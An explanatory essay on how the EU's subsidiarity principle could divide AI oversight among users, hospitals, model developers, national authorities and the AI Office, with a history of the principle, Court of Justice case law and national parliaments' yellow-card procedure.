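# Who should decide what in AI oversight: users, deployers, developers and states, judged by the EU's subsidiarity principle

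## Who can control an AI system, and what subsidiarity means

Several parties share control over an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Individuals use it, organisations offer it to them, companies build it, and governments regulate it. They often disagree about which of them should decide a given matter, such as whether a chatbot may discuss drug doses or how dangerous a model may become before its maker has to add safeguards. Countries with several layers of government have long faced a similar problem, since a town, a region and a capital may each have some claim to decide. The European Union (EU) addresses it with the legal principle of subsidiarity. Under this principle, a higher level should act only where lower levels cannot achieve the aim well enough and the higher level can do better. As law, it applies to the EU and its member states, but the idea is older and broader, and can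 also be applied to a software company or a hospital.

### One hospital's chatbot

Vanderbilt Health, a hospital group in Tennessee, offers its patients an assistant that helps them write to their doctors. The assistant asks for details that the doctor is likely to need and drafts a message. It runs on an OpenAI large language model that the hospital accesses through Microsoft's cloud service. This is a general-purpose AI model, meaning that it can do many different tasks and other organisations can build it into many systems. Vanderbilt adds its own institutional knowledge to every exchange. EU law does not govern care in Tennessee, but if a hospital in Porto offered the same kind of tool on the same kind of model, five parties could change it or stop it.

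The patient is the user, the person who gives an AI system instructions or receives its output. Vanderbilt's patients can decline further questions, rewrite the draft or send their own words unchanged, and a patient in Porto could do the same or telephone instead. These choices don't change what the next patient sees. A patient who suspects a breach of the rules can complain to the authorities but depends on someone else to act.

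The hospital is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work or offers it to others. It decides whether to have a chatbot at all, for which tasks, on whose model and with what instructions, and it can switch the chatbot off for all its patients. Hartford HealthCare, a hospital group in Connecticut, runs a chatbot called PatientGPT that explains laboratory results and answers questions from the patient's medical record. The American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026) quotes the group's chief executive, Jeffrey Flaks, as saying that because the tool sits inside the hospital's own systems, "we are able to monitor and manage this". A hospital usually cannot change the model. If the model's maker has trained it to refuse a subject and offers no setting to lift the refusal, that refusal is a hard limit, which no deployer or user can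 switch off. Some hospitals keep more control. Griot and colleagues' *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* describes an assistant for clinicians that runs entirely within the hospital's secure network.

The developer is the company that builds a model or system and puts it on the market. OpenAI can retrain its model, change what the model refuses or withdraw it, and any of these changes can affect every hospital, bank and school that relies on the model. But OpenAI may know little about how the model performs at any one of them. Its model service retains none of Vanderbilt's patient information, which protects privacy but also means that the company may have no record of a run of bad answers in one clinic. The hospital can see the bad answers but has no easy way to know whether other hospitals get them too.

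A Portuguese market surveillance authority, a national body that checks whether products, including AI systems, comply with EU law, could order the chatbot's withdrawal or recall. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the separate definitions of these terms in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. Withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching customers, while recall applies to a system that deployers already have, which is taken out of service, disabled or returned to its developer. The Portuguese authority's order would, by itself, apply only to the Portuguese market.

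The EU's own powers apply mainly to the model a chatbot runs on. They belong to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and, since August 2026, many systems that run on them. According to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Office can demand technical documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that it can also restrict a model's access to the market, and that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These powers took effect on 2 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline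 Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers developers anywhere in the world who sell in the EU.

The Portuguese authority would normally supervise the Porto hospital's own chatbot. If the model's developer had sold the finished chatbot itself, the AI Office would in many cases supervise both the model and the chatbot, with exceptions listed in CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. EU legislators can also ban a practice outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine bans. The newest, which applies from December 2026, covers systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

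### One organisation, several roles

The AI Act's definitions are a little narrower than everyday speech, and they do not include "user". A patient who uses a chatbot at home is not a deployer, because the definition excludes anyone acting "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". A nurse who uses the same chatbot on the ward does so for the hospital, so the hospital is the deployer. The Act calls the developer a "provider", meaning anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it.

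A hospital can therefore be a developer. If the Porto hospital buys a finished chatbot and runs it, it is only a deployer. If it builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model and offers it under its own name, it is both the developer and the deployer of the chatbot, while OpenAI remains the developer of the model. The Act calls a hospital in this position a "downstream provider". *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a guide by the law firm Steptoe, notes that one organisation can hold different roles for different systems and has to document its assessment. The boundaries between roles can also be unclear. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) singles out the phrase about having a system developed, which leaves open how closely a hospital must direct an outside contractor before the hospital itself counts as the developer. Naming an organisation therefore does not settle who should decide, because that depends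 on the organisation's role.

### Three decisions about the same chatbot

Suppose a laboratory result suggests cancer and the patient asks the chatbot what it means. The chatbot might explain the result at once or tell the patient to wait for the doctor's call. Its content default is what it does when nobody has changed its settings. The hospital has good reasons to want to choose this default, because it knows its patients and how soon a doctor can call them, and the consequences fall mostly on people in its care.

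The model behind the chatbot may also be able to help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Few hospitals could measure that ability, and the victims of its misuse might live on another continent. Spillover is harm or benefit to people outside the group that made a decision, and here it could be very large. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability, or of a stand-in such as the amount of computation used in training, at which extra duties or safeguards begin. The AI Act uses a related idea, "high-impact capabilities", which it ties to the most advanced models of the day, so the standard rises as models improve.

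Now suppose that an update to the model leads the chatbot to give wrong doses, and a patient is gravely harmed. Incident response is the work that follows: somebody has to notice the problem, switch the chatbot off, find the cause and warn other hospitals. A serious incident is generally an event involving an AI system that causes or nearly causes grave harm and that a law or code requires someone to report. The AI Act's definition excludes near misses. It includes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. No single party has everything needed to respond. The hospital can switch the chatbot off and has the patient's record, the developer can trace the fault in the model, and an authority may be the only body that hears from several hospitals.

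### The wording of the treaty

Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union sets out the principle of subsidiarity. Outside the areas of its "exclusive competence", the Union may act "only if and in so far as" member states cannot "sufficiently" achieve the action's aims themselves, whether through their central governments or "at regional and local level". The Union must also be able to achieve them better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action".

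Both conditions must hold, so if the member states already do the job well enough, the test fails even if the EU would do it somewhat better. The words "in so far as" also allow different answers for different parts of an action, so the EU might be justified in setting a common form for incident reports but not in inspecting hospitals. Because the test says scale "or" effects, either can supply the reason. The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* at one point misquotes the "or" as "and", which would make the test harder to pass.

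Subsidiarity is easy to confuse with two other principles in the same article, conferral and proportionality. Conferral means that the EU may act only where the treaties give it power, and all other powers remain with the member states. Proportionality means that an EU action must not go further than its aim requires. An EU law telling hospitals how to treat cancer would probably fail the conferral test. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) allows the EU only to support national policy on human health, apart from certain common safety concerns, and does not allow it to harmonise national laws on that basis. A law on AI products that companies sell across borders is more likely to pass, because the treaties give the EU power over the internal market. The subsidiarity question is then whether member states could regulate those products well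 enough by themselves. Even if they could not, a rule that made the hospital seek approval from Brussels for every change in its chatbot's wording might breach proportionality if a duty to report faults would serve the aim equally well.

"Competence" is the treaties' word for power to act. Where it is exclusive, only the EU may legislate, unless it authorises the member states to do so. Exclusive competence covers only the customs union, competition rules for the internal market, monetary policy for the euro countries, the conservation of marine life under the fisheries policy, and trade policy. Subsidiarity does not apply in these areas. Where competence is shared, as in the internal market, consumer protection, the environment, transport and energy, both levels may legislate, but member states only to the extent that the EU has not. Member states lose the power to legislate on what an EU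 law covers until the EU gives it back, which is a good reason to apply the subsidiarity test before the law passes.

Writing about the AI Act uses "exclusive competence" in a different sense from the EU treaties. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* uses the phrase for the division of enforcement work between the AI Office and national authorities under an existing law. That division does not add AI to the treaties' list of exclusive areas.

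### From Althusius to Maastricht

Johannes Althusius (1557–1630) used his *Politica* (1603) to defend the autonomy of his city, Emden, against its Lutheran provincial lord and the Catholic emperor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) explains that, in his theory, people depend on one another and need associations to support them (*subsidia* in Latin). Families, guilds, cities and provinces are all such associations, and each claims autonomy within its own sphere. In his chapters on *The Family*, Althusius calls families and guilds the "seedbeds of the public association" and criticises writers who leave the family out of politics. The same chapters put the husband in command and require the wife to obey him. This is an early example of a lasting difficulty with subsidiarity, which is that deferring to a small unit means deferring to whoever runs it.

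Pope Pius XI gave the best-known statement of subsidiarity in *Quadragesimo anno*, his 1931 encyclical on the social order. He thought that individualism had destroyed the old associations and left "virtually only individuals and the State", with the state overwhelmed by tasks that others had once handled. He condemned handing the community tasks that people can manage through their own efforts, and thought it just as unjust for a larger association to take over what smaller ones can do. He also conceded that changed conditions had put many tasks beyond small associations. In his view, the state should keep what it alone can do, "directing, watching, urging, restraining", and leave less important matters to others.

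Subsidiarity comes from the Latin *subsidium*, meaning help, particularly from reserve troops. Drawing on this meaning, an essay from E-International Relations argues that the higher level should stay out where it is not needed and give support where the lower level cannot manage. In *Subsidiarity*, the philosopher Follesdal describes the common core as a "rebuttable presumption for the more local unit", so whoever wants to centralise must make the case for it. He also finds versions of the idea outside Europe, such as Mencius's view in the fourth century BC that care for those who could not care for themselves fell first to the family, then to the community, and only then to the ruler.

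EU law drew the principle from more than one source. The European Parliament proposed a version in a draft treaty of 1984. The Single European Act, signed in 1986, included a similar criterion for environmental policy without naming it, and the Maastricht Treaty, signed in 1992, made subsidiarity a general rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle owes much of its recent prominence to its use in calming fears of centralisation in Europe. The Maastricht wording in Philosophy Now's *Subsidiarity and Philosophy* is close to today's, but the Lisbon Treaty, signed in 2007, added the mention of regional and local levels.

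EU law leaves out most of the lower levels that subsidiarity originally covered. Althusius and Pius XI wrote about families, guilds and other associations as well as governments. Article 5(3) covers only the Union and the member states, including their regions and towns. The *Protocol on the application of the principles of subsidiarity and proportionality* opens with the wish that decisions be taken "as closely as possible to the citizens", but the treaty rule gives no patient, hospital or company a claim to decide for itself. Anyone who applies the test to them is drawing on the older tradition or arguing by analogy, not stating EU law.

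### The institutions that apply the rule

The European Commission proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, using the AI Office for AI. Under the ordinary procedure, a proposal becomes law when it is adopted by both the European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, where ministers from the national governments meet. The AI Act's latest amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was adopted under this procedure. Its preamble cites Article 114, on the internal market, as the legal basis and records the Commission's proposal, the transmission of the draft to the national parliaments, and the opinions of several advisory bodies, including the Committee of the Regions.

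National parliaments have no vote on EU laws, but they have eight weeks to object that a draft breaches subsidiarity. If enough object, the institution that produced the draft must review it. After a law has passed, the Court of Justice can annul it for breaching the treaties, including the subsidiarity principle, though as of 2021 it had never annulled a law for breaching subsidiarity.

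## What the subsidiarity test asks and how courts have read it

The subsidiarity test in Article 5(3) compares how well two levels of government can achieve a measure's aim, so the result depends heavily on how lawmakers have described that aim. Walzenbach and Alleweldt (2021), in *Varieties of European Subsidiarity*, point out that whoever determines the objectives largely controls the result. In the EU, the EU's own institutions determine them. The treaties supply general objectives, the Commission writes more precise ones into the preamble of a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council can amend them. Member states take part through the Council, but a government that loses the vote there has to argue about subsidiarity on the basis of an aim it may never have shared.

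### Sufficiency and added value

Once the aim is set, the outcome of the test depends on whether member states can achieve that aim well enough (sufficiency) and whether the EU can achieve it better (added value).

The treaty doesn't specify whether sufficiency depends on what each country can do alone or on what several can do by cooperating. The question arose in the first case that a national parliament has brought before the Court of Justice under the subsidiarity protocol. The French National Assembly challenged a 2024 regulation that relocates asylum seekers from EU countries under pressure to other EU countries. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta compared EU action only with countries acting alone. An advocate general proposes a ruling, which the judges are free to reject. Courthouse News' *French bid to sink EU migration pact hits troubled waters* quotes the law professor Francesco Maiani,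 who hopes that the Court will adopt this comparison. The comparison makes the test easier for the EU to pass, because it doesn't count voluntary cooperation between governments as an alternative. German constitutional law has a similar test for federal laws but takes the opposite view. The German states can coordinate their own laws as a valid alternative to a federal one, as Granat explains in *Subsidiarity as a Principle of EU Governance*.

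EU action can add value through its scale, as when a project costs more than a small country can pay, or through its effects, as when pollution crosses a border. A protocol to the Amsterdam Treaty, signed in 1997, listed three guidelines for when the EU should act: the problem has cross-border aspects that member states cannot regulate satisfactorily; national action alone, or a lack of EU action, would conflict with the treaties or seriously damage other countries' interests; and EU action would bring clear benefits by its scale or effects. The protocol did not specify whether a proposal had to meet all three or only one. The Lisbon Treaty replaced it without offering new criteria, and according to *The Subsidiarity Principle in the EU Treaties*, a study of the test's legal history, the Commission and national parliaments still use the old ones.

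The current protocol requires the Commission to support its claim of added value with qualitative indicators and, where possible, quantitative ones. It does not require the same for the claim that member states cannot manage alone, although EU leaders asked for evidence on both points in 1992. Commission staff are supposed to look at how many countries and businesses a problem affects and how much economic damage it does. But benefits such as better coordination or legal certainty are hard to quantify, so the assessment often ends in a political judgement.

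### How restating the aim changes the answer

Suppose the Commission proposes a regulation that fixes what every hospital chatbot in the EU may tell patients about drug doses. If the aim is to protect patients, Portugal can do much of this itself by making its hospitals test their chatbots, restricting what the chatbots tell patients and requiring reports of mistakes. Most of the patients at risk from those chatbots live in Portugal, and Portuguese regulators know the local medicines and the language. Unless there is evidence that national regulators are failing, the proposal does not meet the sufficiency condition.

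Now suppose the aim stated in the preamble is to have one rule across the single market. Neither Portugal nor Poland can achieve this, however well it regulates, because neither has power over the other's law. Only the EU can make the rule uniform, so the proposal meets both conditions, although nobody has shown that it would make any patient safer or that different national rules cause any difficulty. The regulation's text could be the same in both cases.

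The test is more informative when the aim falls between these two. If the aim is to let developers sell the same chatbot in every member state without costly redesign, the Commission has to find out how many developers sell across borders and what the national differences cost them. It also has to consider whether countries could simply accept products approved in another country. The answer might differ between parts of the regulation, so that common technical documents pass while the wording about doses stays with national authorities.

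Conferral gives lawmakers a reason to choose the market aim, because the EU has the power to harmonise national laws for the internal market but very little power to do so for health. A lawmaker mainly worried about patients may therefore need to describe the problem as a trade problem. Subsidiarity is much easier to satisfy once the proposal has a market aim. Advocate General Juliane Kokott reached this conclusion in a case about menthol cigarettes, advising that member states generally cannot remove obstacles to cross-border trade sufficiently by themselves.

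### Efficiency, self-government and Davies's objection

People who support subsidiarity disagree about why the lower level deserves priority. In a 1998 survey article, the philosopher Follesdal compared several traditions of subsidiarity and found that they support different institutions. Economists of federalism want efficiency, so they look for the smallest unit that bears both the costs and the benefits of a decision. Local officials often know more about local needs and can experiment on a small scale, while a central body can share out large costs and deal with effects that cross local borders. Other traditions value self-government for its own sake or as protection against a distant majority. Follesdal's own account starts from the interests of individuals, which include having some influence over the institutions that shape their lives.

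The difference matters when the higher level would do only a little better. If an EU rule on doses would prevent a few more errors than Portugal's, a supporter of the efficiency reading would probably accept it. Someone who values self-government would also count it as a loss that Portuguese voters could no longer change the rule. The political scientist Robert Dahl, whose work Walzenbach and Alleweldt discuss, wanted people to count a growing sense of individual powerlessness among the disadvantages of a larger association. The treaty's wording fits both readings. The sufficiency condition protects self-government by keeping the EU out where national results are good enough, while the added-value condition is about efficiency.

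Mattias Kumm, a constitutional lawyer, argued in a 2006 article on tobacco regulation for a much closer check on the EU's reasons. Under his test, EU intervention must serve a legitimate purpose, be narrowly tailored to that purpose, and bring benefits in proportion to the loss of national regulatory autonomy. For the chatbot regulation, cheaper cross-border sales might be a legitimate purpose, but a duty to accept products approved elsewhere might achieve it with less interference. Even a well-tailored rule might take away too much autonomy for the benefits it brings if countries have good reasons to differ over what a chatbot should tell a patient. Kumm's test requires the EU to justify the loss of national choice, which the ordinary two conditions do not clearly require.

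Gareth Davies, also writing in 2006, thought subsidiarity was the wrong principle because it takes the higher level's aim as given and asks only who should carry it out. Yet many disputes between the EU and its members are about whether to pursue an aim at all, or how much of another aim to sacrifice for it. A country may accept that only the EU can create a uniform market in some product and still think uniformity matters less than its own policy on health, culture or working life. It has no obvious way to make that argument under Article 5(3), because the test doesn't consider the country's own aim. Davies preferred proportionality, which can weigh the importance of an EU measure against the harm it does to national autonomy.

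The Court's 1996 judgment on working time supports him. The United Kingdom had asked the Court to annul a directive that, among other things, limited the average working week to 48 hours. The Court reasoned that the Council had found it necessary to improve and harmonise the protection of workers' health and safety, and that doing so through minimum standards required action at European level. Once the Council had decided to harmonise, European action therefore followed almost automatically. The Court's reasoning gave no weight to the British preference for leaving working hours to employers and employees.

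The best reply to Davies is that the EU's stated aim should not by itself decide whether the EU or its member states should act. In the French asylum case, Advocate General Ćapeta argued that harmonisation can be a tool of legislation but should not be its goal. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Ćapeta* (2026), a press release on her opinion, she wanted the institutions to give specific reasons why each law needs EU action, beyond a wish to harmonise. On this approach, having one rule across the single market would not count as an aim. The Commission would have to name the problem that different rules cause, and a court could then ask whether member states can solve it.

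A second part of the reply relies on the words "in so far as". Robert Schütze, an EU lawyer, reads subsidiarity as "federal proportionality", meaning that an EU law must not restrict national autonomy disproportionately. This reading makes lower-level aims part of the test, much as Kumm's third condition does.

German experience suggests that such a test can work in court. Under the original wording of the German constitution, federal lawmakers could legislate where this served uniform living conditions. Judges could not apply the clause because lawmakers could draft almost any law to satisfy it. As Granat recounts, a 1994 amendment required federal legislation to be necessary in the national interest, so the federal government had to show a specific need each time. The Federal Constitutional Court then found several federal laws incompatible with the amended clause, including one on junior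 professorships. In 2006, politicians responded by limiting the test to a list of subjects.

The reply saves the principle of subsidiarity by adding the kind of balancing that Davies thought proportionality should do, which concedes a good deal to him. Ćapeta's condition also doesn't deal with every case. "A high level of health protection throughout the Union" is more than a wish to harmonise, and it can still override a country's decision to accept more risk in return for more freedom. The main cases show fairly clearly that Davies is mostly right about the test as the Court has applied it so far.

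### From bank deposits to menthol cigarettes

In *Germany v Parliament and Council* (C-233/94), decided in 1997, Germany challenged a directive that made banks join a deposit guarantee scheme and set a minimum level of protection for savers. One of its complaints was that the lawmakers had not explained how the directive complied with subsidiarity. The Court found enough explanation in the preamble, which discussed what would happen if a bank with branches in several countries could not repay its depositors, and noted that an earlier, non-binding recommendation had failed to produce the desired result. The lawmakers did not have to mention subsidiarity by name, and Germany lost. The case was mainly about whether they had given reasons, so the judges did not look closely at whether the reasons were good.

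Five years later, in *British American Tobacco* (C-491/01), the Court did consider the substance. A 2001 directive limited the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarettes, enlarged the health warnings and banned descriptions such as "light" and "mild". The tobacco companies argued that earlier directives had already removed the barriers to trade, and that nobody had shown that member states were unable to protect public health. The Court defined the aim as removing the barriers that differing national laws still created, while ensuring a high level of health protection. It took the differences between those laws as proof that member states could not achieve this individually, and upheld the directive. This is very close to the second version of the chatbot example, since differing national rules became the reason for replacing them.

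*Vodafone* (C-58/08), decided in 2010, concerned the price of using a mobile phone abroad. An EU regulation capped both wholesale charges between networks and retail charges for customers. Several operators challenged it. The retail cap was harder to defend because national regulators might have been able to control retail prices once the EU had capped wholesale ones. Advocate General Miguel Poiares Maduro thought they might neglect roaming, because it was a small part of their domestic markets and the benefits of cheaper calls crossed borders. He also wanted lawmakers to compare the benefits of EU action with the problems and costs of national action, since their intention alone was not enough. The Court upheld the regulation on the simpler ground that wholesale and retail prices depended on each other, so lawmakers could reasonably treat them together as part of the internal market.

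When it reviewed proportionality in *Vodafone*, the Court also used the Commission's impact assessment, a study of a proposal's likely effects and alternatives. *The Subsidiarity Principle in the EU Treaties* treats this as the start of a trend towards asking for evidence. The trend was uneven. In a 2011 case about value added tax, the Court accepted as enough a statement in the preamble that the EU could harmonise the tax systems better.

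In case C-508/13, Estonia challenged a 2013 directive that sought to reduce paperwork by limiting what governments could require small companies to put in their annual accounts. Estonia already had an electronic reporting system, and it argued that the lawmakers had failed to consider its situation. The Court dismissed the case in 2015. It held that subsidiarity requires only that the EU be better able to achieve the aim as a whole, and does not limit EU action according to the situation of any single member state. A country that has already solved a problem at home therefore gets no exemption. This makes sense for a law that has to apply everywhere, but it means that a country's good performance matters little unless many others perform well too.

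Poland made a more substantial argument in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-358/14). The 2014 Tobacco Products Directive banned cigarettes with characterising flavours, including menthol. Poland argued that the main markets for menthol cigarettes were Poland, Slovakia and Finland, so those countries could deal with any health problem themselves. Kokott replied that the important points were the large cross-border trade in cigarettes and the differences between national rules on flavours, and that differences in consumption did not matter in themselves. In 2016 the Court rejected Poland's claim. It accepted for the sake of argument that member states might protect health better by themselves, but said that trade would still be obstructed if some countries allowed menthol cigarettes and others banned them. Because the health aim and the market aim depended on each other, the EU was better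 placed to pursue both. The Court also disputed Poland's facts, because menthol's market share was above the EU average in at least eight other countries.

On the same day, the Court decided *Philip Morris* (C-547/14), in which tobacco companies also challenged other parts of the same directive and lost. The Court said its task was to check whether detailed reasons entitled the lawmakers to conclude that the EU could achieve the aim better. The European Parliament notes that the Court judged those reasons by their context as well as by the wording of the act. The Commission's proposal and impact assessment could therefore make up for a brief preamble.

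*Vodafone*, *Estonia* and *Poland* all depend on the idea that linked aims belong together. This is often sensible, since a health rule can split a market and a market rule can weaken health protection. But it lets the EU pursue an aim that member states could achieve themselves, because that aim is linked to one they could not. The Court has not explained how close the link must be, and lawmakers can create one when they draft the preamble.

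### Manifest error

The Court asks whether the EU's lawmakers made a manifest error, meaning a mistake so clear that their assessment cannot stand. It does not decide for itself which level would do better. Suppose some studies find that national rules on hospital chatbots work well, while others find serious obstacles to trade. An EU regulation would pass this test if the lawmakers had examined relevant evidence and could reasonably have chosen EU action, even if the Court would have weighed the studies differently. In the menthol case, Kokott found no manifest error, citing the "lively" cross-border trade in tobacco and the differences between national laws.

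The Court still gives the EU's lawmakers similar freedom when it reviews proportionality. On 12 November 2026 it dismissed seven Polish challenges to EU climate laws, including the rule that new cars must produce no carbon dioxide emissions from 2035. According to *Treibhausgasemissionen* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgments, the legislature has wide discretion where it must make complex political, economic or technical choices. A measure breaches proportionality only if it is manifestly unsuitable for its aim. Proportionality, Davies's preferred principle, would therefore do little to help member states unless the Court applied it more strictly.

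By 2021 the Court had never annulled an EU act for breach of subsidiarity, and that appears to still be true. The European Parliament's account of the principle, which covers events up to September 2025, mentions no exception. The French asylum case could have led to the first annulment, but Ćapeta advised the Court to dismiss it. She found most of the National Assembly's claims inadmissible because they concerned conferral, costs or the usefulness of relocation. The one admissible claim was that member states could manage large arrivals of asylum seekers better than the EU, and she found nothing in the Assembly's arguments to support it. eucrim's database entry, *Case C-553/24*, lists her opinion but no judgment.

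The opinion may still matter for future cases. Elspeth Guild, a law professor quoted by Courthouse News, thought it notable that Ćapeta examined the evidence behind the EU's justification instead of simply accepting it. That would be closer than the Court's usual review, although the judges may not follow Ćapeta's approach. In this case, it led to the same result.

### Why challenges to competence do better

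The EU's Court of Justice has struck down EU laws on conferral grounds. The best-known example is *Tobacco Advertising* (C-376/98), decided in 2000. Germany challenged a directive that banned almost all advertising and sponsorship by tobacco companies, which the EU had adopted under its power over the internal market. The Court held that this was not a general power to regulate the market, and that a law based on it must genuinely aim to remove obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. Banning tobacco advertising in cinemas, or on parasols and ashtrays in cafés, did nothing to help trade in the products concerned. The Court annulled the whole directive, so it did not need to rule on Germany's separate complaint about subsidiarity.

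In the more recent minimum wage case (C-19/23), Denmark asked the Court to annul a 2022 directive on adequate minimum wages. Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou proposed that the Court do so, as Agence Europe's *CJEU advocate general proposes annulling directive on adequate minimum wages* reported. In November 2025 the Court annulled only two provisions, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the validity of a large part of the Directive* (2025). One listed the criteria that countries with a statutory minimum wage had to consider when setting and updating it. The other prevented those countries from lowering the wage if they adjusted it automatically by an index. The Court left the rest of the directive in force, including its provisions on collective bargaining over wages.

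The Court based this annulment on a limit to the EU's powers, not on subsidiarity. EUR-Lex's *Case C-19/23* (2025), the official notice of the judgment, refers to Article 153(5) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which excludes pay from the EU's powers over social policy. The Court was concerned with EU law directly interfering in how countries determine pay, so it could separate the provisions that did this from those that did not. It did not have to decide whether Denmark or the EU would set better wages.

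This helps to explain why competence challenges have a better record. A court can compare a law's aim and content with the powers in the treaty. In the Polish climate cases, the Court explained that a law's legal basis must depend on objective factors that judges can review. It excluded the law's likely effects because any assessment of them is bound to be speculative. The subsidiarity test, however, requires predictions about what member states would do without the EU law and how much better the EU's result would be.

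A successful challenge to the EU's competence does not always prevent it from legislating for long. After *Tobacco Advertising*, the EU adopted a narrower ban on advertising in the press, on the radio and online, which the Court upheld in 2006. Stephen Weatherill, an EU lawyer, has described the Court's case law as a drafting guide, since lawmakers can learn from each judgment which words a new proposal needs. They can also learn this from judgments on subsidiarity, where the required words are easier to supply.

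### Why judges hold back

Judges have several reasons for restraint. The choice between levels of government involves political values, and the treaty gives no measure of "sufficiently" or "better". If judges applied these words strictly, they could replace lawmakers' judgement with their own on questions that lawmakers are better equipped to answer. Some scholars also think that the Court of Justice has long favoured European integration and is wary of a principle intended to limit that integration. This is hard to prove, because a court that simply deferred to lawmakers would have decided most of these cases the same way.

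Defenders of judicial restraint point to how the EU makes laws. Under the ordinary procedure, a law needs a qualified majority in the Council, so most national governments have already accepted that the EU should act. These governments stand to lose power, and they know more than the judges about what they can do at home. On this view, strict review would let one government win in court what it had lost in a vote. But the outvoted governments are the ones most likely to need subsidiarity, and those in the majority may welcome an EU law because it spares them a difficult debate in their own parliaments.

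Other scholars want stricter review of lawmakers' reasons without asking judges to choose the best level themselves. Weatherill has urged the Court to insist more firmly that lawmakers explain their choices openly. Kumm would go further and replace the manifest error standard with his three-part test. Thomas Horsley, another EU lawyer, questions the debate's starting point because he thinks the Court does apply subsidiarity, but under other headings. Requiring better reasons is probably the safest of these reforms. Judges are used to checking whether an explanation fits the evidence, and a government that has to explain why national action fails may discover that national action would work. The weakness of requiring reasons is that a skilled drafter can give good ones for a decision already made.

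The European Parliament's 2021 working paper proposed a different judge, an independent subsidiarity chamber composed of the presidents of national constitutional courts. Such a chamber might be less inclined to favour the EU, though its members could be biased towards national power. In the tobacco cases, the Court of Justice pointed to an earlier safeguard, the political check on subsidiarity that national parliaments carry out before a law passes.

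## How national parliaments review subsidiarity, and why the review rarely changes a law

The early warning mechanism lets national parliaments object to EU proposals on subsidiarity grounds. The Lisbon Treaty introduced it, and it has applied since December 2009. Parliaments have a reason to review proposals carefully, because they lose power when the EU legislates. But the institution that made the proposal, nearly always the Commission, decides whether their objections are right.

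### From a proposal to a yellow card

Suppose again that the Commission wants to fix what every hospital chatbot in the EU may tell patients about drug doses. The European Union's *Protocol (No 2) on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2016) requires it to consult widely before proposing the regulation, unless the matter is exceptionally urgent. The proposal should contain a detailed statement, with some assessment of the cost, that lets readers judge whether the regulation respects subsidiarity and proportionality. The Commission sends the draft to the national parliaments at the same time as to the European Parliament and the Council.

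Each national parliament, or either chamber of a parliament that has two, then has eight weeks to send a reasoned opinion, a formal statement of why it considers that the proposal breaches subsidiarity. The eight weeks start only when the text is available in all the official languages. For one proposal dated 20 May 2025, they started with the European Commission's letter of 16 June, *Transmission pursuant to Protocol (No 2) to the Treaty on European Union* (2025). National parliaments may consult regional parliaments that have legislative powers, but their opinions very rarely show whether they did, according to *National Parliaments’ Scrutiny of the Principle of Subsidiarity* (Jaroszyński, 2020).

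Every country has two votes, whatever its population. Portugal's single-chamber parliament casts both, while Germany's Bundestag and Bundesrat have one each. The 27 member states therefore have 54 votes, and the consequences of reasoned opinions depend on how many of those votes they represent.

| Procedure | Share of votes | Votes needed out of 54 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow card | One third | 18 | The Commission must review the proposal and give reasons for its decision |
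| Yellow card for police and criminal justice | One quarter | 14 | The same |
| Orange card | More than half | 28 | The Commission must also justify keeping the proposal, and either the European Parliament or the Council can reject it |

After a yellow card, the Commission may maintain, amend or withdraw its proposal. The orange card is stronger, but it exists only under the ordinary legislative procedure. If the Commission keeps the proposal after an orange card, the European Parliament and the Council must consider the subsidiarity question before they finish their first reading. The proposal falls if 55% of the Council's members (15 of the 27 governments) or a majority of the votes cast in the European Parliament find that it breaches subsidiarity. If too few national parliaments object to trigger either card, the EU institutions must still "take account" of each opinion, but they do not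 have to review the proposal.

If Portugal's parliament objected to the chatbot regulation, it would supply two of the 18 votes needed, and at least eight other parliaments would have to object within the same eight weeks.

### Strikes, fraud and posted workers

Parliaments have reached the yellow card threshold three times, first in 2012 over a proposed regulation on strikes, known as Monti II. The Court of Justice had held in two 2007 judgments, *Viking* and *Laval*, that industrial action could unlawfully restrict a company's freedom to do business in another member state. The regulation was meant to rebalance that freedom and the right to strike, according to Agence Europe's *“Monti II” regulation, Commission backpedals* (2012). Unions, employers and governments all reacted strongly.

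The European Commission (2013) counted twelve reasoned opinions on Monti II, representing 19 of the 54 votes, one more than needed to trigger a review. Many of the parliaments argued that the EU had no power over the right to strike or had chosen the wrong treaty article, which are objections about conferral. Some also doubted that the regulation would add anything useful. In "Yellow Card, But No Foul", an article on the case, the lawyers Federico Fabbrini and Katarzyna Granat take the view that the procedure should be limited to subsidiarity.

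The Commission withdrew the proposal in September 2012, explaining that it was unlikely to win enough political support. This was plausible because the treaty article behind the proposal required every government in the Council to agree. In a later scrutiny report, the UK Parliament complained that the Commission "did not concede" a breach of subsidiarity. Agence Europe's *“Monti II” withdrawn to relief of social partners* (2012) reports that employers and unions both welcomed the withdrawal, for different reasons. The yellow card probably helped to end the proposal, but it may not have been decisive.

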